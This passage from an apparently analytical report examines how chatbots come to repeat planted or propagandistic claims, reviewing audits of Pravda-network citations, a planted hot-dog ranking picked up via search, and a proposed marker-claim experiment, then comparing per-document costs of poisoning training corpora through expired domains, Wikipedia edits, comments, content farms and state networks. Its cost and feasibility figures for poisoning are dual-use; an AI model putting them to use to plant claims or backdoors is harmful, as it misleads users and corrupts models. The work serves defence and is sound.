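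Citation counts can also be too low. GDI noticed that Claude searched the web in two ways, one of which left no links in the answer, so GDI had to read each answer to work out which sources Claude had used.

Language made the biggest difference in the Latvian audit, where Russian answers cited hostile-state sources nearly nine times as often as Latvian ones. ISD found little difference between English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. The two results are compatible because Russia's state outlets supply a large share of the news in Russian and a small share in the other five languages. When Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues ran a comparison for Sweden's 2026 election, 20.9% of Russian answers cited such sources. This suggests that much of the effect comes from using Russian, whatever the country, and that Latvia's Russian-language media add to it.

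Averages across chatbots also hide large differences between them. In Alyukov and colleagues' audit, Copilot produced 28 of the 34 answers with Pravda links, while Gemini, which never cited Pravda, produced 14 of the 21 answers that confirmed a false claim. Repeating a question can change the answer too. GDI asked Mistral the Volnoye question eight times and got a different answer each time. The answers ranged from denying that there was any evidence to stating the capture as fact.

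The number of answers overstates how much an audit has tested. The 416 answers came from 52 combinations of 13 questions and four chatbots, and all 34 Pravda citations came from five of those combinations. One more question that drew such citations could have noticeably raised the 8% citation rate. Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025) reports that four of five chatbots cited Kremlin-friendly sources, but its journalists asked only four questions. Its result also can't be compared with the 8%, because it is a share of chatbots rather than of answers.

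Another problem is that Demos tested older models, including GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small 3.2. OpenAI objected that its model had been retired from ChatGPT and was available only through its programming interface. Mistral objected that Demos had tested a raw model without the reasoning and checks built into its assistant. Both objections are reasonable, and Miller's description of the five as "frontier" models overstates their standing in July 2026. The 16.6% figure is better evidence about cheap models that other companies build into their products than about the leading chatbots.

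### Auditors with something to sell

NewsGuard sells ratings of news sites, and GDI has supplied advertisers with lists of sites to avoid. Both would benefit if AI companies paid for help choosing sources, and reporting a high failure rate helps promote that service. Their figures could still be right, but this commercial interest makes it more important that outsiders can check them. According to flyingpenguin, NewsGuard declined to release its full list of prompts. Alyukov and colleagues, who declared no competing interests, published their questions and data.

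NewsGuard's test with NPR is easier to trust. NewsGuard supplied the false stories and fact-checks and put the questions to the chatbots, but NPR judged the answers by rules it published. NPR also ran the same questions through ordinary search engines, which hardly any other audit did, and counted a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false story. By this measure, chatbots failed less often than search engines, and the AI summaries above search results failed more often than search engines.

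GDI tested its proposed exclusion list of 191 sites on Claude. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list and for one with it. But the list made no clear difference to how often the answers agreed with the false claim, which they did in 10 of 34 cases in one condition and 13 in the other. Thirty-four pairs are too few to rule out a moderate benefit, though the result fits what Tonneau and colleagues found about blocklists and search results.

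### Grooming or data voids?

Alyukov and colleagues concluded that chatbots cite Pravda because of data voids, not LLM grooming. They reasoned that successful grooming would produce Pravda links across all kinds of questions, but the links appeared only for narrow claims that reputable outlets had not covered. They inferred that chatbots cited Pravda for lack of better sources. They also doubt that the network deliberately targets data voids, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

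The finding about narrow questions is convincing, but the two explanations are compatible. A publisher that copies everything will end up as the only source on subjects nobody else covers, even if it didn't choose them. The chatbot could not have cited Pravda pages that did not exist, whether or not there was a void. A network set up to influence chatbots would leave the same pattern of citations as one set up to please a sponsor.

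Their audit also provides little evidence about grooming through training. Each chatbot could answer with or without searching, and the researchers classified the links it returned, which are evidence about search. Of the 21 answers that confirmed a false claim, 17 cited no Pravda site. Those claims might have come from other websites, from training, or from a bad guess. The researchers argue against guessing, because several chatbots made the same mistakes and none invented web addresses, but they admit they can't rule it out.

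The Latvian audit complicates the data-void explanation. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, where the assistants had other sources to choose from. Russian state media and institutions dominated the hostile citations, and the Pravda network supplied only 1% of them. The answers that cited state sources were often factually sound. Filling voids with good journalism wouldn't fix this, but changing how the assistants rank Russian-language sources might.

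Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found no increase before the election and take this as a sign that retrieval practices, rather than coordinated interference, caused the differences. But the lack of an increase is stronger evidence against a last-minute campaign than against a permanent one, because state outlets and the Pravda network publish all year and their influence on search results could be constant.

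The audits do agree that the Pravda network itself is usually a minor source for chatbots. ISD found two Pravda links in 300 answers. Even when questions were written to match Pravda's own stories, only about one answer in eight linked to it, nearly always with some sign of doubt. Alyukov and colleagues point out that chatbots present the network's claims as fact only when a user asks something very specific about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards fail. Chatbots that repeat Kremlin claims usually have more prominent sources for them.

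### False claims that came from search

The clearest case of a planted claim reaching chatbots is from February 2026, when a technology journalist spent 20 minutes writing a page on a personal website that ranked the best hot-dog eaters among technology reporters. The page put the journalist first, citing a championship that doesn't exist. Less than 24 hours later, Google's Gemini app, the AI summaries in Google Search and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, while Claude was not. Schneier (2026) quotes the journalist's account in *Poisoning AI Training Data* and introduces it by saying that creating a website is all it takes to poison training data.

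The chatbots must have found the page by searching, because developers don't collect a page, filter it, train a model on it and release that model within a day. The answers also changed after the journalist edited the page. Before the edit, they sometimes suggested that the ranking might be a joke, and for a while afterwards they seemed to take it more seriously. A model relying only on its training could not have picked up the edit.

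The page succeeded because nobody else had ranked reporters by this skill, so a search had one obvious result. Publicity then added other pages on the topic. A reader who asked Grok about the ranking on the day of Schneier's post got an explanation of the stunt, including the journalist's name and the outlets that had covered it.

On 20 October 2026 a fake video accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. Within two weeks Google's and Microsoft's AI tools had repeated the video's false claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, recorded 39 major chatbot errors in five months of testing. Some chatbots gave correct answers days later, often citing Full Fact's articles, but others kept giving wrong ones.

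The dates in NPR's test also point towards search. The 15 false stories first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and the testers questioned the chatbots in mid-July. Few if any of the chatbots could have trained on the newest stories, so both the debunkings and the failures on those stories presumably depended on search results.

Miller says the Demos report concerns the manipulation of live retrieval, which works without changing the model. flyingpenguin objects that Demos never tested whether the answers came from retrieval, and that the models could have remembered the group's claims from training. This objection is plausible for answers that merely agreed with a claim, but much weaker for the 437 distinct links the models supplied, because a model working from memory often makes up web addresses.

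flyingpenguin is on firmer ground about intent. Miller reports that 98% of the group's pages allowed AI crawlers unlimited text extraction and takes this as a sign that the pages were set up for machines. flyingpenguin replies that a standard WordPress plugin applies the same setting by default, and that it also appears on Demos's own release page.

Even when a claim comes from search, training may affect what the model does with it. NPR reports that Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others found that adding fact-checking articles to a model's training data may greatly improve its answers about false stories. In a separate working paper, Wack found that AI tools give inaccurate answers more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. A model that learned about a hoax in training could recognise it in search results, and one trained on a lot of propaganda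 might be less likely to.

### Models working without search

To isolate the effect of training, an audit needs the model to answer without searching. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) comes closest to this among the chatbot audits. It tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, and three versions of it with further training, Lapa and MamayLM for Ukrainian users and Saiga for Russian ones. The researchers describe no search tool and gave the models no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer usually adds), so search was almost certainly off. They also turned off the randomness in the models' output.

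They asked each model about ten disputes over the war and Ukrainian history, such as whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation, in English, Ukrainian and Russian. For each dispute, the model had to divide 100% between the internationally recognised position and the Kremlin's. They used two formats, a structured one that asked for arguments first and a short conversational one, and collected 240 scores in all.

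In the structured format in Russian, Saiga gave the recognised position 78% of the time on average, MamayLM 77.5%, Gemma 70% and Lapa 50.5%. Lapa, which was built for Ukrainian users, therefore resisted the Kremlin's version least, while Saiga, built for Russian users, resisted it most. Kamińska and Klynina suggest that Lapa's further training contained little political argument, while Saiga's included Russian-language writing that rebuts these claims. They didn't examine either collection, so this is a guess.

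These results are good evidence that training alone can shift a model's answers on propaganda themes and that the language of the question matters, but they are poor evidence about the effect of planted material. Russian officials and writers have made some of these claims for generations, so the claims would appear in any large corpus even if nobody had planted them. The differences between the four models come from fine-tuning, which outsiders can rarely influence.

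The scores are also unreliable. On whether Ukrainians and Russians are separate peoples, Gemma wrote in Russian that the evidence for the recognised position was much stronger, but gave it only 35%. In the conversational format it gave the same position 75%. On Crimea, all four models gave 75%, and two of them produced identical text. The researchers attribute the agreement to the large amount of legal documentation about Crimea. However, it is strange for two separately fine-tuned models to produce identical text, so an error in the experiment is also possible.

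Waight and colleagues and DFRLab tested whether models could complete known texts. Such tests are better at tracing a text to training, but they don't show that a model treats the text as true or would repeat its claims when a user asks an ordinary question.

### A test that could isolate training

A better experiment would turn search off, compare claims published before and after the model's training cut-off (the date its training data ends), and include invented claims that nobody has published. The invented claims would measure how often the model agrees with plausible falsehoods that were absent from its training data. The table lists what could make a model repeat each kind of claim.

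| Claim | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| Planted before the cut-off | Training or guessing | Training, search or guessing |
| Planted after the cut-off | Guessing | Search or guessing |
| Invented and never published | Guessing | Guessing |

The effect of training is then

training effect = (share of early planted claims repeated) − (share of invented claims repeated), both with search off.

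With search off, the claims planted after the cut-off should score no higher than the invented ones. If they do, search was still running, the stated cut-off is wrong, or the planted claims are easier to guess. Testers should also ask about well-known events from after the cut-off, which the model should be unable to describe.

Such a test needs many more questions than most of these audits used. A standard approximation for the number of claims in each group is

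n ≈ 16 × r(1 − r) ÷ d²,

where r is the average rate of repetition and d is the difference the researchers want to detect, with an 80% chance of finding it. Suppose a model accepts 10% of invented claims and 15% of planted ones. Then r is 0.125, d is 0.05, and each group needs about 700 claims. If training raised the rate by only two points, each group would need about 3,900. Asking the same 13 questions again and again is no substitute, because the answers to one question tend to resemble each other.

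It is also hard to invent claims comparable to real propaganda, because propaganda usually grows out of things people already believe. Researchers could avoid this problem with marker claims, which are harmless fictions with randomly chosen details, such as the founding year of a museum that doesn't exist. If each year were picked at random from 100 possibilities, a model would guess it correctly 1% of the time. A model that gave the right years far more often, with search off, could only have learned them from the planted pages or copies of them. Seiden and colleagues' test websites used unique details in much the same way.

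If a chatbot did not repeat the markers, the result would be harder to interpret. The pages might never have entered the corpus, or they might have entered it too few times for the model to learn them. Researchers could separate these possibilities by publishing different markers on one page, ten pages, a hundred and a thousand, and then searching any open corpus built from the same crawls. They would also have to keep the markers out of the news until the test was over. The hot-dog ranking would be a poor marker because the training data for a model trained after February 2026 probably also includes articles explaining the joke.

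Ordinary chatbot apps don't always let users turn search off, so outsiders would mostly have to test models through programming interfaces. This experiment needs a raw model without search, so OpenAI's and Mistral's complaint that Demos tested raw models instead of finished assistants wouldn't apply. Developers could run the experiment more easily than outsiders, since they can check their own corpora for each planted page.

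## What each route costs, on one scale

The studies so far report costs in different units. For $60, a buyer controls about 41,000 images for a year. For $5, Alber and colleagues got 2,000 medical articles, but they never had to place them on a website. Planting a backdoor through comment sections takes about 6,300 comments, with no dollar cost given. To decide which route to close first, a developer needs the same measure for each. The most useful one is the cost per document that ends up in the finished corpus.

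### Cost per included document

If each attempt costs *a* and succeeds with probability *p*, an outsider makes 1/*p* attempts on average for every document that gets in, and so spends *a*/*p* on it. Other costs don't depend on the number of attempts. Let *F* be the one-off cost of setting up, *h* the yearly cost of keeping the material online, *T* the number of years it has to stay there, and *n* the number of documents that get in. Then

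cost per included document = a/p + (F + h × T)/n.

Someone who buys the expired domains in LAION-400M pays only a yearly cost, which works out to $60 ÷ 41,000, or about 0.15 cents per image. If nobody downloaded the list until the second year, the cost would be 0.3 cents.

If *p* is off by some factor, the cost is off by the same factor. Graf and colleagues estimate that getting 250 documents into a corpus would take between 100,000 and 1 million pages, or 400 to 4,000 pages per document, so the cost per document is also uncertain by a factor of ten.

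*T* differs a lot between routes. A Wikipedia edit has to last until the snapshot program copies the article, a comment until the next crawl, and an expired domain until somebody downloads the list. Once a crawl has stored a page, the outsider can stop paying for it, but still has to wait for a developer to prepare the corpus, then train and release a model. When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched FineWeb in 2026, its newest crawl was from June 2025. This delay makes training a poor route for a claim about next month's election, whereas a page planted for retrieval can reach chatbots within a day.

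### What the text costs

A million tokens of output from GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, cost $0.50, as Franzen reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026). The same amount from the flagship GPT-6.2 Astra cost $40 in November, according to the price tracker *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026). The last two columns below assume that 4% of pages pass the filters, as on the typical well-covered host in Ostendorff's study, so the outsider has to write 25 times as much text as gets through.

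| Text in the finished corpus | Tokens | Luna | Astra | Luna, 4% pass | Astra, 4% pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 documents of 1,680 tokens | 420,000 | $0.21 | $17 | $5 | $420 |
| 0.001% of a trillion tokens | 10 million | $5 | $400 | $125 | $10,000 |
| 0.1% of a trillion tokens | 1 billion | $500 | $40,000 | $12,500 | $1 million |

These figures leave out the prompts. Prompt tokens cost a fifth as much as output tokens, so a prompt as long as the finished page would add 20% to the cost. The figures also leave out discounts. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* page listed most of its text models at half price for work submitted in batches.

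Prices at the cheap end of the market have fallen fast. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) reports that a million output tokens from the previous Luna model cost $6 in June 2026 and $1.20 from 30 July. The September release brought the total fall to twelvefold in three months. Woolf adds that, without the July cut, Luna would have lost to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. DeepSeek's newer V4.1 Flash costs 4 yuan (roughly 60 US cents) per million output tokens, and twice that at peak hours (TechNode, 2026).

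In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that, over a longer period, the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), dates that trend from 2023. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, and two years later the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year. The slower rate probably fits better here, because models have been able to write a passable web page for years. At that rate, the $500 in the table would fall to about $106 in a year. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, not writing, and Roodman and Bye call them an imperfect proxy for the market cost of AI.

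Alber and colleagues paid $5 for about 1 million tokens of medical misinformation, which would cost 50 cents from Luna. The saving hardly affects the total. To deliver the largest dose in the table through 500-token pages on new websites, the outsider would need 2 million documents in the corpus, which means 50 million collected pages at a 4% pass rate. Even if the crawler took 1,000 pages from every site, Common Crawl's limit for unknown domains in 2022, the outsider would need 50,000 sites. The sites would cost more than Luna's text if each cost more than 25 cents a year.

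With Astra's text, the sites become the larger expense at $20 each. That figure would fall to 40 cents if the crawler took 20 pages per site, which is nearer the usual number for small sites. Writing can therefore be the main expense, but only for someone who uses a flagship model, wants a very large dose, and manages to get crawlers to take the maximum number of pages from cheap sites.

### Five routes compared

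In the table, "measured" means that researchers observed the figure, and "derived" means that it was calculated from observed figures under a stated assumption. Cells are marked "unknown" where any number would be a guess. Text prices are Luna's and assume 50 tokens per comment and 500 per farm page.

| Route | One attempt | Attempts per included document | Fixed costs | Cost per included document |
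|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expired domains (images only) | No charge per image (measured) | 1 if users skip checksums (derived) | $60 a year (measured) | 0.15 cents (derived) |
| Wikipedia edits | No fee (measured); labour (unknown) | 15 in English, 4 to 105 elsewhere (derived) | Replacing banned accounts (unknown) | 15 times the labour on one edit (derived); in dollars (unknown) |
| Planted comments | 0.0025 cents of text (derived); placement (unknown) | 25 without moderation (derived); with it (unknown) | Software and accounts (unknown) | 0.06 cents of text (derived); the rest (unknown) |
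| Content farm | 0.025 cents of text (derived) | 25 pages, range 2 to 1,000 (derived) | Domains and hosting (unknown) | 0.6 cents of text, range 0.05 to 25 cents (derived); sites (unknown) |
| State-scale network | Text and translation (unknown) | 60 to 1,500 articles (derived) | Staff and servers (unknown) | $25 to $625 per $1 million spent (derived); budget (unknown) |

Expired domains are the only route with a complete price, which is very low. That price is for images, applies only if the developer doesn't filter them after downloading, and varies between datasets. Based on the $1,000 purchases that Carlini and colleagues priced, an image costs at most about 0.13 cents in COYO-700M, 7 cents in Conceptual 12M and $5 in PubFig, an old collection of celebrity faces.

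For the text routes, the cost of placing the text is nearly always missing. If posting a comment cost one cent, the 25 comments behind each included page would cost 25 cents to post, 400 times the cost of the text in them. The Wikipedia row has no price because its placement cost is missing too.

The last row divides the 2.4 million articles on the Pravda network's English site by the roughly 40,000 of its pages in Common Crawl, or by the 1,600 of those that would survive a 4% pass rate. The row is a rough guide at best, because the page count is about a year older than the article count. The text is again a small part of the cost, and whoever pays for the network spends the money on servers, software and people. If the network's 15 million articles averaged 500 tokens, Luna could translate all of them for about $4,500, including the cost of reading the originals.

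### The assumption that matters most for each route

For expired domains, the inclusion probability depends on whether the person downloading the images checks them. A full check lowers it from nearly 1 to 0, however much the domain buyer spends. If nine in ten users checked, the buyer would reach a tenth as many datasets for the same $60.

The Wikipedia estimate depends most on the outsider knowing when the snapshot program will reach an article. Carlini and colleagues put the average time to detect vandalism at 2.5 hours. With one snapshot a month, an edit made at a random time and lasting 2.5 hours would have about a 1 in 290 chance of being captured, so the outsider would need about 290 edits per article instead of 15.

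Moderation, which the simulation couldn't measure, decides the cost of comments. If it stopped 99 comments in 100, the 25 attempts would become 2,500.

For a content farm, the cost depends most on the pass rate. Faulty text from Poison Fountain passed C4's filters 50.8% of the time and DCLM's 0.1% of the time, so the farm needs between 2 and 1,000 pages for each one included. DCLM's pipeline rejected almost everything in that test, so the upper figure may be too high. The number of pages the crawler takes from each site also varies, from a median of 9 in the worst-linked tier to the limit of 1,000. Together, these ranges mean the farm needs between 0.002 and 110 sites for each included document, a spread of more than 50,000-fold, which is far larger than any plausible change in the price of text.

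For a state network, the largest uncertainty is how much of the budget to count, and a better crawl audit wouldn't settle that. If the Pravda sites exist for reasons unrelated to AI, their owners would publish the articles anyway, and the extra cost of getting some of them into a corpus is close to zero. If the sites exist to influence AI models, the whole budget counts.

### What defenders pay

Computing is a minor expense for defenders too. Ettinger and colleagues spent about $11,300 running their filters over 252.6 billion documents, or 4.5 cents per million. Defenders mostly lose unpoisoned data or time.

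| Defence | Effect on the outsider's cost | What the defender gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Strict checksums on images | Closes the expired-domain route (derived) | 1.8 million of the 2.9 million CC3M images still online (measured) |
| One-day hold on Wikipedia snapshots | Up to 5 times higher (derived) | One day's delay per snapshot (derived) |
| FineWeb's text filters instead of C4's | About 4 times higher for Poison Fountain's text (derived) | 43% of the ordinary pages that C4's filters keep, and over 99% of the technical documentation (derived) |
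| Removing readers' comments | Closes the route wherever software can find the comments (derived) | All genuine discussion there; amount (unknown) |

Enforcing checksums protects against replaced images but also discards many harmless ones. In CC3M, expired domains hosted about 34,000 images, so a user who discards every image that fails its checksum loses more than 50 harmless images for every one that an outsider with unlimited money could have replaced. For an outsider with $1,000, the ratio is nearly 700 to 1. A developer who needs every image can reasonably accept the risk, at least while nobody has found a real attack.

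Holding a snapshot for a day is the best trade-off in the table because it loses no legitimate text and relies on corrections that volunteers already make. But it protects little of the corpus, since Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply only 0.04% of the tokens in Olmo 3's training mix.

Stricter text filters cover the whole web, but moving from C4's rules to FineWeb's removed a much larger share of genuine documentation than of the faulty text that imitates it. This comparison uses only one tool's output, and a filter built to check facts might do much better.

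A defence that multiplies the outsider's cost by four or five also achieves little where that cost is a fraction of a cent. Raising the cost of a farm's text from 0.6 cents to 2.4 cents per included document won't deter anyone. The same multiplier could matter for placement, because the outsider would have to find, pay for or maintain four times as many sites. Developers therefore gain more from closing a route, or from making each placement harder, than from tightening standards generally.

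For web data with no trusted original to compare against, Carlini and colleagues suggest relying on consensus, for example accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. An outsider would then have to control that many similar sites, so the cost of each included document would rise with the number required. The developer would lose every honest page that exists on only one site, which probably includes most of the useful text about small towns, rare diseases and minority languages. The rule would also favour an operation like the Pravda network, which already publishes the same story on dozens of sites.
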